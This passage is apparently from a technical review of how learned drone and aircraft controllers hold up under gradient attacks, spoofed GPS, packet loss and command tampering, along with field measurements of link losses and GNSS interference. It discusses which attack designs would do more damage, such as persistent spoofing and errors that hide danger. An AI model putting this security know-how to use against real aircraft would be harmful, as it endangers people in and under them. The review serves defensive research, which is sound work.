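The result also does not show that the plain networks are robust. An attack that relies on poor Q values may fail only because those values are poor, just as the gradient of a badly trained critic misdirects the attacks described earlier. A fairer test would use SafeDQN-X's safety network to time and compute attacks on the plain network, or train a separate adversary against each policy.

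Wang and colleagues conclude that such a controller's design should be explainable to its users but closed to outsiders. Secrecy would make this attack harder, but it would offer less protection against someone who trains a copy of the controller from recorded flights. Anyone with a receiver can collect much of that flight data from aircraft that broadcast their positions.

### Gradient attacks and packet loss together

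Messages always arrive in that simulation, but the 2023 study by Panda and Guo adds random packet loss to the attacks and examines the conflicts, collisions and fuel consumption of simulated drones. It compares a "safe" deep Q-network with a plain one. The safe network is probably that of Wang and colleagues or a close variant, because its name, the plain baseline and two of the three measures match their work. The abstract does not give the network's origin.

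The abstract says the safe network mitigates the attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues found that their best safe network was the most vulnerable. Both could be true if one statement refers to the number of collisions under attack and the other to the increase in collisions caused by the attack. The abstract does not settle this, because it gives no figures for attacks, packet loss or the two combined.

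Testing whether an attack and packet loss together increase collisions by more than the sum of their separate effects requires four conditions: no stress, attack only, packet loss only, and both. Suppose a policy collides in 2% of flights without stress, 6% under attack and 5% with packet loss. If the two effects simply add up, the rate under both is 9%. A measured rate of 15% would suggest an interaction of six percentage points. With 500 flights in each condition, the standard error of the interaction estimate is about 2.2 points, so the test would probably detect an interaction of that size. It could easily miss one of three points.

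The effect of a lost message also depends on how the software handles the gap. If a policy receives data on its three nearest neighbours and messages from the nearest one stop arriving, hold-last-value keeps that aircraft in the list at its last reported position. If the software instead deletes the aircraft, the fourth-nearest takes its place, and the policy receives a complete and plausible list that omits the most dangerous aircraft.

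*Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations* (Fremond, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also examines message loss, in a ground-based conflict-resolution service for drones and air taxis. Some variants of the service were trained with position noise, communication loss and sensor defects, and one was trained in ideal conditions. The most resilient variant was trained with several of these problems at once. In tests with non-cooperative traffic, it had a third as many critical safety violations as the variant trained in ideal conditions.

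The threefold improvement covers the whole mixture, so we can't tell from it how much damage message loss does alone. A ground service is probably more sensitive to message loss than an onboard policy. If the service receives position reports and sends back instructions, both have to arrive, so an independent 10% loss in each direction makes 19% of exchanges fail.

The resilient variant coped with mixed cooperative and non-cooperative aircraft as long as the non-cooperative ones did not change their intentions. Fremond and colleagues report a modest weakness when all the traffic was non-cooperative and intentions changed in flight. They also simulated airliners and light aircraft sharing airspace with drones, and concluded that this mixture remains hazardous for a ground service with a short look-ahead time. A light aircraft at 60 metres per second and a drone at 20 approach each other head-on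 at 80 metres per second. With a look-ahead time of 30 seconds, the service first detects the conflict when they are 2.4 kilometres apart, and they cover a third of that distance during a ten-second outage.

### Noisy positions and a geometric rival

Random position errors are a milder stress than calculated ones. Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, trained one policy with Gaussian noise on the observed positions and another without. They compared both with the Modified Voltage Potential, a geometric method that uses no learning. It projects each aircraft along its current course and, if two will pass too close, calculates a velocity change that moves the predicted closest point of approach out of the protected zone.

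The learned policies consistently had fewer losses of separation than the geometric method. Training with noise made only a minor difference to safety. This fits the theory that random errors across many inputs largely cancel, while errors calculated by an attacker add up. A policy's tolerance of noise, with or without special training, is therefore weak evidence that it can resist an attack.

Both learned policies tended to change speed and stay on course, which may be one reason for their tolerance. When two aircraft meet almost head-on, a small sideways error can reverse the decision to pass left or right, whereas slowing down requires no such choice. But slowing down does not resolve a true head-on encounter, so the policies' advantage over the geometric method could depend on how many of these encounters the traffic contains.

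The comparison also used a geometric method that had not been adapted for position error. A designer who knew the size of the error could enlarge the method's protected zone or filter the positions first. The result therefore favours learning over one standard method, but does not show how learning would compare with a conventional system designed for noisy data.

### False positions among cooperating aircraft

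In Wang's simulation, the aircraft around the one with a learned policy never react. When every aircraft runs a learned policy, an attack on one also affects its neighbours. Brenton Pieper's 2024 MIT thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Advanced Air Mobility Systems*, simulated cooperating aircraft and falsified the observations of only one. The attack required no access to the internals of that aircraft's policy, which makes it more realistic than one that uses the network's gradients. It raised the risk of near mid-air collisions at several traffic densities. Cooperating policies learn how their neighbours usually respond, so a deceived aircraft is a hazard even to those with correct data. Training against the worst case made the aircraft more robust.

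Interference with satellite navigation can affect many aircraft at once. Small drones broadcast their positions through Remote ID, and each drone gets its position from its own satellite receiver. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, simulated errors in the whole traffic picture, including each drone's own position. Their drones, modelled on Amazon's MK30, fly two routes of about 10 kilometres that first cross and later merge. The drones cannot leave their routes, but once a second a shared policy either changes each drone's speed by 2.57 metres per second or keeps it the same. Two drones less than 100 metres apart count as a near mid-air collision.

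At each step, with probability R, the attack adds a calculated error to the observation. The error can shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres, the speed by 2 metres per second and the heading by 5 degrees. The table gives approximate results from 100 simulated episodes at each level.

| Policy | Near-zero near mid-air collisions up to | Near mid-air collisions per episode at R = 0.95 |
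|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct observations | R = 0.25 | 18 |
| Trained under attack | R = 0.35 | 5 |

After training the ordinary policy, the team froze it and trained a second, hardened policy on corrupted observations. They penalized the hardened policy for deciding differently on the true and corrupted versions of a situation, and for departing from the original policy's decisions on correct data. Without the second penalty, training became unstable, and the hardened policy had many near mid-air collisions even with no corruption.

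These results probably understate what an attacker could do, because the simulated errors are independent from one second to the next. At R = 0.35, the chance that a given ten-second stretch is entirely corrupted is about one in 36,000, so correct data soon return. Someone who spoofs satellite navigation, however, can move the reported position steadily in one direction for minutes. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the hardened policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

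The direction of the errors also matters. The attack searches for the false observation with the lowest predicted value, so it makes the traffic look as bad as possible. This is a flaw because the attacker wants the action that is worst for the true situation, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it in an earlier attack. A drone that overestimates the danger may just slow down. The errors clearly did harm, perhaps because slowing at the wrong moment can create a new conflict, but errors that hide danger might do more.

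In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated errors that make aircraft appear further apart than they are and make approaching aircraft appear to move away. They compared two ways of protecting a policy trained on correct data, with about 65 drones per episode. Both methods start from the most dangerous situation consistent with the observation, which they find by moving each pair of drones closer together by the largest assumed error and raising the closing speed.

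An action filter then checks the policy's choice with a formula that combines separation and closing speed one second ahead, and replaces any choice that fails. An observation filter gives the policy the pessimistic situation and accepts the resulting action. The observation filter reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%, while the action filter made a negligible difference.

Zongo and Wei conclude that a policy with learned safety behaviour should keep the authority to decide. The action filter may have failed largely because it looks only one second ahead. Two drones 200 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second will be 180 metres apart a second later, or at most 183 metres if one slows as much as the simulator allows. A single action changes the distance so little in that second that the formula will often accept all three actions or none. A policy that receives a more pessimistic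 picture can start to slow many seconds earlier. An action filter that looked further ahead might have done better.

The test was also favourable to the observation filter, because the simulated attack moves drones apart in the observation and the filter moves them back together. If the filter assumes the right size of error, it nearly reverses the attack. A harder test would use errors in other directions, such as errors along the routes that change which drone appears to reach a crossing first.

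### How far a silent neighbour moves

Zongo and colleagues do not model packet loss or delay, but their figures indicate how large the effect could be. Under hold-last-value, an aircraft keeps using the last position it received from a neighbour. At the cruising speed of 20 metres per second, that position is 60 metres behind the true one after three seconds without data, which equals the largest error their attack introduces in either position coordinate. After five seconds the error is 100 metres, the distance that defines a near mid-air collision.

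This error has a consistent direction, unlike noise. As a drone approaches a crossing, its last reported position is always further from the crossing than the drone itself. Other drones therefore overestimate the time they have, even without an attacker.

The remedy described earlier estimates the neighbour's position by assuming it continues at its last reported speed. After a five-second gap, this estimate is off by about 38 metres if the neighbour brakes as hard as the simulator allows. The method takes a few lines of conventional code and no retraining, so any study that credits a learned policy with tolerating packet loss should include it as a baseline.

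### What simplified traffic can show

A network computes the same response to a false observation in a simulator as in an aircraft, so a simulated attack can prove that a small change in the inputs reverses a decision. Whether that decision leads to a collision depends on everything outside the network, which the simulator simplifies. Some of these simplifications make simulated collisions more likely than real ones, and others make them less likely.

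The simulation has no height dimension, so aircraft cannot climb or descend to avoid a collision, which exaggerates the danger. Simulated aircraft also follow commands perfectly, which understates it. A speed change of 2.57 metres per second within one second requires an acceleration of about a quarter of gravity, and a loaded drone in gusty air may need longer. The collision rate also depends on how much traffic the designer includes and how often routes cross. SafeDQN-X's 2.0% collision rate therefore does not predict the rate in any real city, but comparing policies on the same 500 cases is still informative.

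The behaviour of other aircraft matters just as much. In the policy-switching study by Panda and Guo, the drone receives ADS-B data on the closest moving obstacle, which might be another drone on a predefined path. The policy steers indirectly by setting three parameters of a path planner based on fluid flow, which smooths the route. Results for this and the group's other hardened policies, including the one in *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2024), may not carry over to traffic in which all aircraft react to one another.

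In the simulation by Zongo and colleagues, every drone reacts, but they all use the same policy and so share its weaknesses. If two drones due to reach a crossing at the same time both receive false data and slow down equally, they still arrive together. Drones from several manufacturers might avoid this failure and introduce others, such as two policies that each rely on the other aircraft to give way.

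Some simulators also change the traffic after a failure. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a near mid-air collision removes both aircraft from the simulation. This prevents one event from being counted repeatedly, but it thins the traffic, so the task gets easier for a poor policy as its failures accumulate. It also hides any later conflicts the two aircraft would have caused.

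The attacks are simplified too. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the attacker can alter the target's position, which an aircraft would normally store on board. The attack also changes the aircraft's speed and the two components of its velocity separately, although they describe the same motion. A basic consistency check might detect the mismatch. An attacker who had to keep these values consistent would have fewer choices and would probably do less damage at the same ε.

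These experiments mostly test a policy without the other layers of protection around it. A separate collision-avoidance system or a controller on the ground could catch some of the policy's mistakes. But if the collision-avoidance system relies on the same broadcast positions as the policy, false data can cause errors in both.

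## Learned controllers that stabilise the aircraft: simulations and flight tests

A policy that keeps an aircraft upright has much less time to correct an error than one that keeps it away from other traffic. The separation policies of Zongo and colleagues make one decision per second, whereas learned inner loops commonly issue 25 to 100 commands per second. If a drone's tilt error grows exponentially at the rate of 3 per second assumed earlier, an error of 2 degrees reaches 40 degrees after one second without correction. A separation policy usually still has time for another correction after one second, because a drone cruising at 20 metres per second has moved only 20 metres.

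An inner-loop error can cause loss of control instead of loss of separation. *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026) lists loss of control in flight among the leading contributors to aviation accidents.

An inner loop is harder to attack from outside than a controller that relies on broadcasts, because it mainly uses onboard sensors. An attacker has to break into the flight computer, interfere with the sensors, or block the radio link if the control computer is on the ground. An inner loop can also fail without an attack if the aircraft behaves differently from the model used in training.

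### Training against a wrong aerodynamic model

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) simulated a 4.9-kilogram aeroplane with a 2.1-metre wingspan. Their learned policy adjusts the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle 25 times a second to follow figure-eight paths in wind, so it both stabilises and guides the aircraft.

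A second network, the adversary, changes the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments, within limits on size and speed taken from flight data. The two networks train in turn, with opposite rewards. The policy's observations contain ordinary sensor noise but no false data, so it trains against altered physics, not gradient attacks.

The team compared this method with training on random changes within the same limits. They trained four networks for each setting and flew each one 1,000 times. The test adversary had trained against a conventional controller, so it was new to all of the networks.

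| Training | Rounds | Average distance from path | Largest distance, averaged over flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Adversarial training gave the worst results after 100 rounds and the best after 500. Its advantage is clearest in the maximum error, which was lower for all four networks trained for 500 rounds against the adversary than for any network trained on random changes. The two groups' average errors overlap slightly, and four networks per group is a small sample.

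Marquis and colleagues also trained a policy for 1,000 rounds and compared it with a conventional controller that switches between settings designed for different manoeuvres. Under adversarial changes, the learned policy was off the path by 2.77 metres on average, compared with 5.96 metres for the conventional controller. The learned policy's largest error averaged 8.02 metres, more than the 6.46 metres in the first test, so longer training did not clearly reduce the largest errors, though the adversary may have differed between the two tests.

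The simulated position sensor's horizontal error has a standard deviation of only 3 centimetres. GNSS spoofing that shifted the reported position by 10 metres would put the aircraft about 10 metres off its path, even if the policy coped well with unfamiliar aerodynamics. Flight tests are still future work.

### Commands altered after the policy issues them

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) considers an attacker who changes the policy's output but leaves its observations alone. The flight computer keeps each command in memory until the motor software reads it, and malicious code could overwrite the command there. Checks on the observations would not detect this, because the policy has received correct data and chosen a sensible command.

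ASGARD puts a second network, called the monitor, between the policy and the motors. During training, a teacher version receives information about the attack, such as which command it targets, and learns to restore the original command. A student version then learns to make the same corrections using only the last 80 time steps of the aircraft's motion and its own past commands. The student runs at every step, whether or not there is an attack.

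The team tested it on a simulated quadrotor that flies to random waypoints. The attack adds an error to the pitch command, the roll command, the thrust command, a gain that scales the speed, or all four at once. The comparison includes a plain policy and ARMOR, a training method designed to handle false sensor data. Each table cell gives the share of flights that completed the mission, then the share that crashed. The rest ran out of time.

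| Command attacked | Plain policy | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% / 69% | 25% / 57% | 95% / 0% |
| Roll | 19% / 80% | 23% / 75% | 94% / 0% |
| Thrust | 61% / 3% | 68% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| Speed gain | 64% / 35% | 85% / 14% | 94% / 0% |
| All four | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 67% / 10% |

The combined attack changes each command by at most 1 unit, while the single attacks change pitch by up to 4, thrust by up to 5 and the speed gain by up to 15. An attacker who used the larger errors on all four commands would probably lower ASGARD's 67% further.

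ASGARD's performance varied more under attacks that were absent from its training. A version trained only on speed-gain attacks completed 96% of missions under a thrust attack but 44% under a pitch attack. When the error in the roll command grew gradually, the fully trained version completed every mission, while ARMOR completed none.

The paper also reports how far the drone drifted, but drift is a poor indicator of safety. The plain policy drifted 0.36 metres on average under the combined attack and crashed every time, whereas ASGARD drifted 0.39 metres under the roll attack and completed 94% of its missions.

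Ordinary software might be able to do the monitor's job exactly. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the attacker can change the stored command but not the networks, which are in read-only memory. A program could therefore rerun the policy on the same inputs just before the command goes to the motors and use the new result, provided the policy always gives the same output for the same input. The study does not test this simpler defence. Either method would fail if the attacker overwrote the command after it was corrected, though the monitor does shorten the time available for tampering.

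The study does not cover attacks on sensors or the communication link, and it leaves open the question of transfer from simulation to a real drone.

### Learning when to block commands

When the control computer is on the ground, an attacker can block its commands to the aircraft. Haroon and colleagues trained a network to choose when to block them. They simulated a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. While the link is blocked, the motors keep applying the last command they received.

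Each simulated system had four controllers. One was a conventional linear controller that sent a command at every time step, which was 0.04 seconds for the quadrotor. The other three were learned, and they also chose how long to wait before sending the next command. Training rewarded them to different degrees for sending fewer commands.

The trained attacker observes the aircraft's motion and can block the link for up to 0.32 seconds before deciding again. The other two attackers follow fixed rules. The periodic attacker blocks the link for 0.16 seconds at every other decision, and the greedy attacker blocks it for 0.32 seconds whenever a model predicts that the held command will move the aircraft further from balance in the next step.

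The trained attacker caused a failure in every episode, for all 12 combinations of system and controller. A failure means that an angle or position left its permitted range. The table shows how many seconds of blocking it took to make the quadrotor fail, averaged over the episodes that ended in failure.

| Quadrotor controller | Average time between commands | Periodic | Greedy | Trained attacker |
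|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.04 s | 1.99 s | 2.07 s | 0.76 s |
| Learned, frequent commands | 0.11 s | 0.60 s | 1.56 s | 1.07 s |
| Learned, medium | 0.21 s | 0.64 s | 1.85 s | 1.24 s |
| Learned, infrequent commands | 0.26 s | 0.92 s | 1.83 s | 0.65 s |

The trained attacker needed less blocking than both alternatives against two of these four controllers, but periodic blocking needed less against the other two. The trained attacker had the lowest average in six of the 12 combinations, but only four of those leads met the paper's own criterion, which allows for variation between training runs.

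The greedy attacker brought down the conventionally controlled quadrotor in 58% of episodes. Its average blocking time of 2.07 seconds covers only those episodes and leaves out all the blocking in the 42% that the quadrotor survived, which makes the attacker look more effective than it was.

The team repeated the quadrotor test, first giving the attacker noisy data and then giving it positions but no speeds. The trained attacker still caused a failure every time and needed less blocking than both rivals. However, all these repeats used the learned controller with infrequent commands, against which the attacker had already beaten both rivals.

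The timing of an outage can matter more than its length. A single 3.2-second block from the start of the flight brought down the conventionally controlled quadrotor in 91% of episodes. The trained attacker needed an average of 0.76 seconds of blocking, usually split into more than one block. A drone that starts near balance probably needs little correction, so holding its first command does limited harm, whereas a later block can hold a strong correction that soon becomes wrong.

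Periodic blocking of the command link brought down the learned controllers in less than half the time it took to bring down the conventional one. This is weak evidence against learning, because the learned controllers also sent far fewer commands. The learned controllers had run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches to a simpler backup controller when the aircraft nears a safety limit, but the backup's commands had to cross the same blocked link. A backup on board the aircraft, with its own sensors, would avoid this problem.

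### Small fixed-wing aircraft in flight

Learned attitude control has moved from simulation to real aircraft. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2019) trained a controller in simulation that reached the requested attitude and speed in more cases than a PID controller. PID, the standard method, corrects an error based on its current size, accumulated total and rate of change.

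The team then tested a learned controller on a real Skywalker X8, a small flying wing with one propeller. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021) reports that the controller's performance was comparable to that of the PID controller in the open-source ArduPlane autopilot. The network sets the two control surfaces on the wings, and three minutes of simulated flight were enough to train it. Training with realistic actuator delays and varied aircraft dynamics was crucial for the transfer to the real aircraft.

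During the flights, the team switched off the random variation in commands that the algorithm uses to explore in training. The controller can run on a fraction of the onboard computer's capacity, so it does not need a radio link to keep the aircraft stable. The study tested whether a controller trained in simulation could fly a real aircraft, but it did not test attacks or packet loss.

The network receives 14 quantities from each of the last 10 time steps, or 140 inputs. If all inputs were equally influential, the earlier estimate implies that a calculated attack could have about 20 times the effect of one standard deviation of random noise. This is an upper estimate because several inputs describe the same motion, and an attacker might not be able to change them separately.

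Even with correct data, a controller can meet situations in real flight that never occurred in training. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes six flights at a stationary virtual target and eight at a moving one. In the simulator, an engagement ended when the aircraft reached the target. In real flight, the aircraft continued past it, and in three of the six stationary-target flights the policy made an aggressive manoeuvre to bring the target back into view. The onboard video also showed the aircraft yawing back and forth significantly. The paper mentions pilot stick inputs, so a person could apparently intervene. These difficulties came from the transfer to real flight, not from an attack.

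### Racing drones and policies that adapt

*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with state-of-the-art results in autonomous quadrotor racing, and Salehi and Pattabiraman cite 2023 work by Kaufmann and colleagues that reached champion level. Racing shows that a learned policy can control a quadrotor near its physical limits, but not how the policy would respond to false or missing data. An uncrewed drone can also crash on a closed course with little risk to people.

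Learned quadrotor controllers usually stay fixed after training. According to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, this limits how well they adapt to changing conditions. A fixed policy also lets an attacker prepare an attack against it. Learning during flight could remove the attacker's advantage, but false data could then teach the policy the wrong response.

Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia combines training before flight with learning during flight in a simulated Cessna Citation business jet. In fault tests, the controller compensated well for a shifted centre of gravity and for aileron faults, but only partly for a weakened elevator. These faults change how the aircraft responds, but the controller can still receive correct sensor readings of that response. It can no longer rely on those readings when an attack alters its observations.

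### Vertical take-off aircraft

The aircraft most like an air taxi is a one-kilogram model with a half-metre wingspan. In *A Learning-based Control Methodology for Transitioning VTOL UAVs*, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a neural-network policy to fly it through the transition between wingborne cruise and hover. Two of the aircraft's three rotors tilt. The policy sets all three rotor speeds and both tilt angles, so it performs inner-loop control as well as path following.

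In simulation, the policy kept the aircraft an average of 0.86 metres from its target path, compared with 2.36 metres for a PID controller. The real aircraft then flew a planned path from cruise to hover and landed. The paper shows this flight in one figure but gives no measured errors, so the flight shows that the transition is possible but not how reliably the policy performs it.

Lin and colleagues run the network on a server to save onboard computing power and battery charge. The server sends commands to the aircraft by Bluetooth 100 times a second, so the inner loop depends on a radio link, as in the blocking study by Haroon and colleagues. If the model had an instability of 3 per second, the average outage would have to be shorter than about 0.17 seconds, or 17 commands, according to the theory for bursty links. The paper describes no onboard backup for a lost connection and no test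 with lost packets or an attack.

*Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) describes another learned controller, flown on a wingless quadrotor with tilting rotors. The policy converts a desired position and orientation directly into rotor and tilt commands, and it went from simulation to the real aircraft with no further training. The flights tested physical robustness with outside disturbances and changes in payload, but the paper's summary lists no test with false or missing data.

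That study compared the learned policy with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the aircraft. Model predictive control held position more accurately, but the learned policy moved between poses faster and had a more consistent orientation error. For an air taxi hovering over a small landing pad, position accuracy might matter more than speed.

### The X-62A

The largest aircraft in these tests is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flight tests with AI agents in December 2022. Later tests included simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, these involved 21 flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet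 of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, so a pilot had little time to step in.

In 2026, the X-62A flew tests of an agent that evades missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes more than 100 test points with the agent in direct control of the aircraft. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* says the agent learned by reinforcement learning in simulation. The simulator reproduced the X-62A's control laws, so these laws probably still converted the agent's commands into control-surface movements. In that case, the agent chose the manoeuvres while conventional software kept the aircraft stable.

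In tests in April 2026, software used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards another. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler calls the software an AI agent but does not say how it was trained.

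FlightGlobal reported in 2024 that a safety pilot is always on board when the X-62A flies autonomously. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) adds that the test pilots can disengage the agent. Kohler describes tests of software rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding set operating limits. These safeguards make it possible to fly experimental software, but because of them the flights do not show how safe the agent would be alone. The public accounts describe no test of gradient attacks or packet loss, though the Air Force might not publish one.

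### Attacks in real flight

There appears to be no published flight test of a gradient attack on a learned flight controller. The closest work is Belkadi's (2024) bachelor's thesis, *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors Against Cyber-Attacks*. Belkadi trains one network to disrupt a quadrotor's control signals with limited effort and another to counter the disruption. He evaluates the attacks in simulation and uses separate real flights to test how two quadrotors follow a path.

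The team could test the attack in flight without a real break-in by adding software to the aircraft that changes each observation before it reaches the policy. They could start with a very small ε and increase it between flights. A conventional controller with separate, unaltered sensor data could take over if the aircraft tilted too far. FGSM should need little enough computation for this with a small network, but the calculation must finish within the control interval, or the test would measure the effect of a delay as well as the attack.

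## Measured link losses and satellite-navigation interference

Engineers choosing an ε or a packet loss rate for such a flight test would want to know what aircraft already encounter. Most simulations assume both values. Engineers can check those assumptions against field measurements, but the measurements are rarely in the same units as the simulations.

### How many position broadcasts arrive

The ADS-B loss rate is the most relevant one for tactical deconfliction. *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013) cites an average error rate of about 33% and predicts that it will rise as more aircraft use the channel.

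According to *CABBA* (2023), a proposal for authenticating ADS-B messages, previous studies count a message as lost if any receiver in range has no record of it. By that definition, eight receivers that each independently miss 5% of messages have a combined loss rate of 34%. If the 33% figure uses the same definition, an aircraft listening to one neighbour may miss far fewer messages.

Distance and traffic density increase the losses. *Impact of UAVs Equipped with ADS-B on the Civil Aviation Monitoring System* (2023) simulates a ground station that loses about 60% of the messages from aircraft 50 kilometres away. With 200 airliners within 50 kilometres and 20 drones within 5 kilometres, the station receives 46.6% of messages on average. Doubling the number of drones lowers this only to 45.3%, but the probability of a position update falls from 92.3% to 86.9%, so failed updates become 70%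 more common.

In the same simulation, single losses are 1.7 to 3.4 times as common as two losses in a row. Independent losses at rates of 30% to 60% would give similar ratios, so there is no sign that losses come in bursts. However, the simulated losses come from message collisions and a channel model, so they are weak evidence about losses in streets where buildings block the signal. *A cloud-assisted ADS-B network for UAVs based on SDR* (2022) reports that ADS-B ground stations are not designed to cover very low altitudes.

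A loss rate per message also differs from a loss rate per decision. Aircraft broadcast their position about twice a second, so a policy that decides once a second has two chances to receive each neighbour's position. If losses are independent, it misses both messages 11% of the time when 33% of messages are lost, and 36% of the time when 60% are lost.

For messages sent every T seconds, the average age of the last position received is

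(T/2) × (1 + p)/(1 − p)

This formula gives a delay of 0.5 seconds at 33% loss and 1 second at 60%. *CABBA* has a similar formula, but it counts at most two consecutive losses and gives 0.91 seconds at 60%. An aircraft flying at 90 metres per second moves 45 metres during a 0.5-second delay.

### Cellular and satellite links to drones

Command links lose far fewer packets, but many arrive late. In *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) flew drones with a 4G (LTE) modem and a Starlink satellite terminal over semi-rural terrain in the United States.

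| | LTE | Starlink |
|---|---|---|
| Packets lost | 29 of 5,159 (0.56%) | 25 of 3,627 (0.69%) |
| Round-trip time | About 80% under 150 ms | 95% under 50 ms |
| Worst reported delay | A rise of 275 ms at a change of cell | Over 800 ms, in a ground test with the antenna tilted 60° |

Late packets also count towards p. If a controller must receive a reply within 150 milliseconds, p on the LTE link is about 20%, or 36 times the share of packets that never arrived. Such a deadline matters most when the inner loop runs on a ground computer.

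Even 0.56% is high for remote piloting. In *Analyzing Real-time Video Delivery over Cellular Networks for Remote Piloting Aerial Vehicles*, Baltaci, Cech and colleagues cite a requirement of 99.999% communication reliability, which allows one failure in 100,000. Demonstrating that reliability with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent messages with no failures.

The packet counts do not show whether losses came in bursts, but the drone's handovers between cells suggest that at least the delays clustered. Chintareddy and colleagues counted 217 handovers in one hour-long flight. The rate rose from 2.2 per minute near the ground to 7.1 per minute at roughly 90 to 140 metres, where the largest delay increases also occurred. Slightly more than half of the handovers shortened the round trip. The logger sampled only once a second, so the data cannot show whether outages stay below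 the 0.18 seconds that the earlier inner-loop example allows.

Chintareddy and colleagues attribute the extra handovers mainly to altitude, because a high drone has a clear line of sight to many cells. But the drone also switched from vertical to fixed-wing flight as it climbed, and higher speed can increase handovers too. Among the studies Baltaci and colleagues reviewed, some found more handovers at higher altitudes, one found fewer and two found no connection.

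Starlink's performance hardly varied with the drone's attitude in flight: round-trip time had a correlation of about 0.04 with roll and −0.11 with pitch. A correlation over a whole flight can still miss the effect of a rare steep bank, and the ground test shows how much a badly pointed antenna can affect performance.

Baltaci and colleagues provide some of the most relevant evidence on flights over cities. In a study published in 2022, they made about 90 flights over central Munich and its outskirts, sending video over LTE from heights of up to 120 metres. The video delay stayed below 300 milliseconds up to about 95% of the time, so it was longer for at least about three minutes per flight hour. This delay includes video processing, so it overstates the delay of a short command. Performance varied with location and network operator.

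Link problems persist on 5G networks. In *5G Aero* (Bordin and Madhukara S., 2025), a small 5G drone met the industry standard for command latency with and without a clear line of sight. *ReDrone5G* (2026) reports that a public 5G network kept a drone operating but did not consistently meet the trial's latency targets. A private network had a lower average delay, but the delay of its control messages varied more. Ghazanfari and colleagues note that public data on link changes at urban altitudes and speeds remain scarce, so designers cannot yet get a typical outage length for an air taxi from published measurements.

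### Counting satellite-navigation interference

Interference with satellite navigation has become common in airline traffic, but organisations count it in different ways. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) uses both incident reports (IATA, 2026) and recorded flight data (Business Today, 2025). *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites the tracking site GPSWise. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* gives a total from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026) gives national figures for Latvia, and Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026) gives them for Finland.

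| Count | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IATA, incident reports | Change from 2023 to 2025 | Jamming +67%, spoofing +193% |
| IATA, flight data | GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 31 in 2022, an estimated 59 in 2025 |
| GPSWise | Affected flights per day | About 900 |
| ICAO | Events, January 2023 to September 2024 | 36,253 |
| Latvia | Cases | 26 in 2022, 1,276 in 2025, 379 in January–April 2026 |
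| Finland | Cases | 1,704 in 2025, 421 in January–February 2026 |

These figures can differ greatly even when they describe similar traffic. IATA counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about 106,000 a day. At 59 losses per 1,000 flights, that would mean 6,300 losses a day, seven times GPSWise's number of affected flights. One flight can lose GPS several times, and some losses may have causes other than interference. ICAO's total averages about 1,700 events a month, while EconoTimes also cites a working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month.

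The trend is uncertain as well. Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) quotes an earlier IATA statement that spoofing incidents rose by 500% from 2023 to 2024. If both IATA figures came from the same data, spoofing reports must have halved in 2025. A change in the data or the counting method could also explain the difference. In early 2026, Latvia's count fell by 5% from a year earlier, while Finland's daily average was about 50% above its 2025 average.

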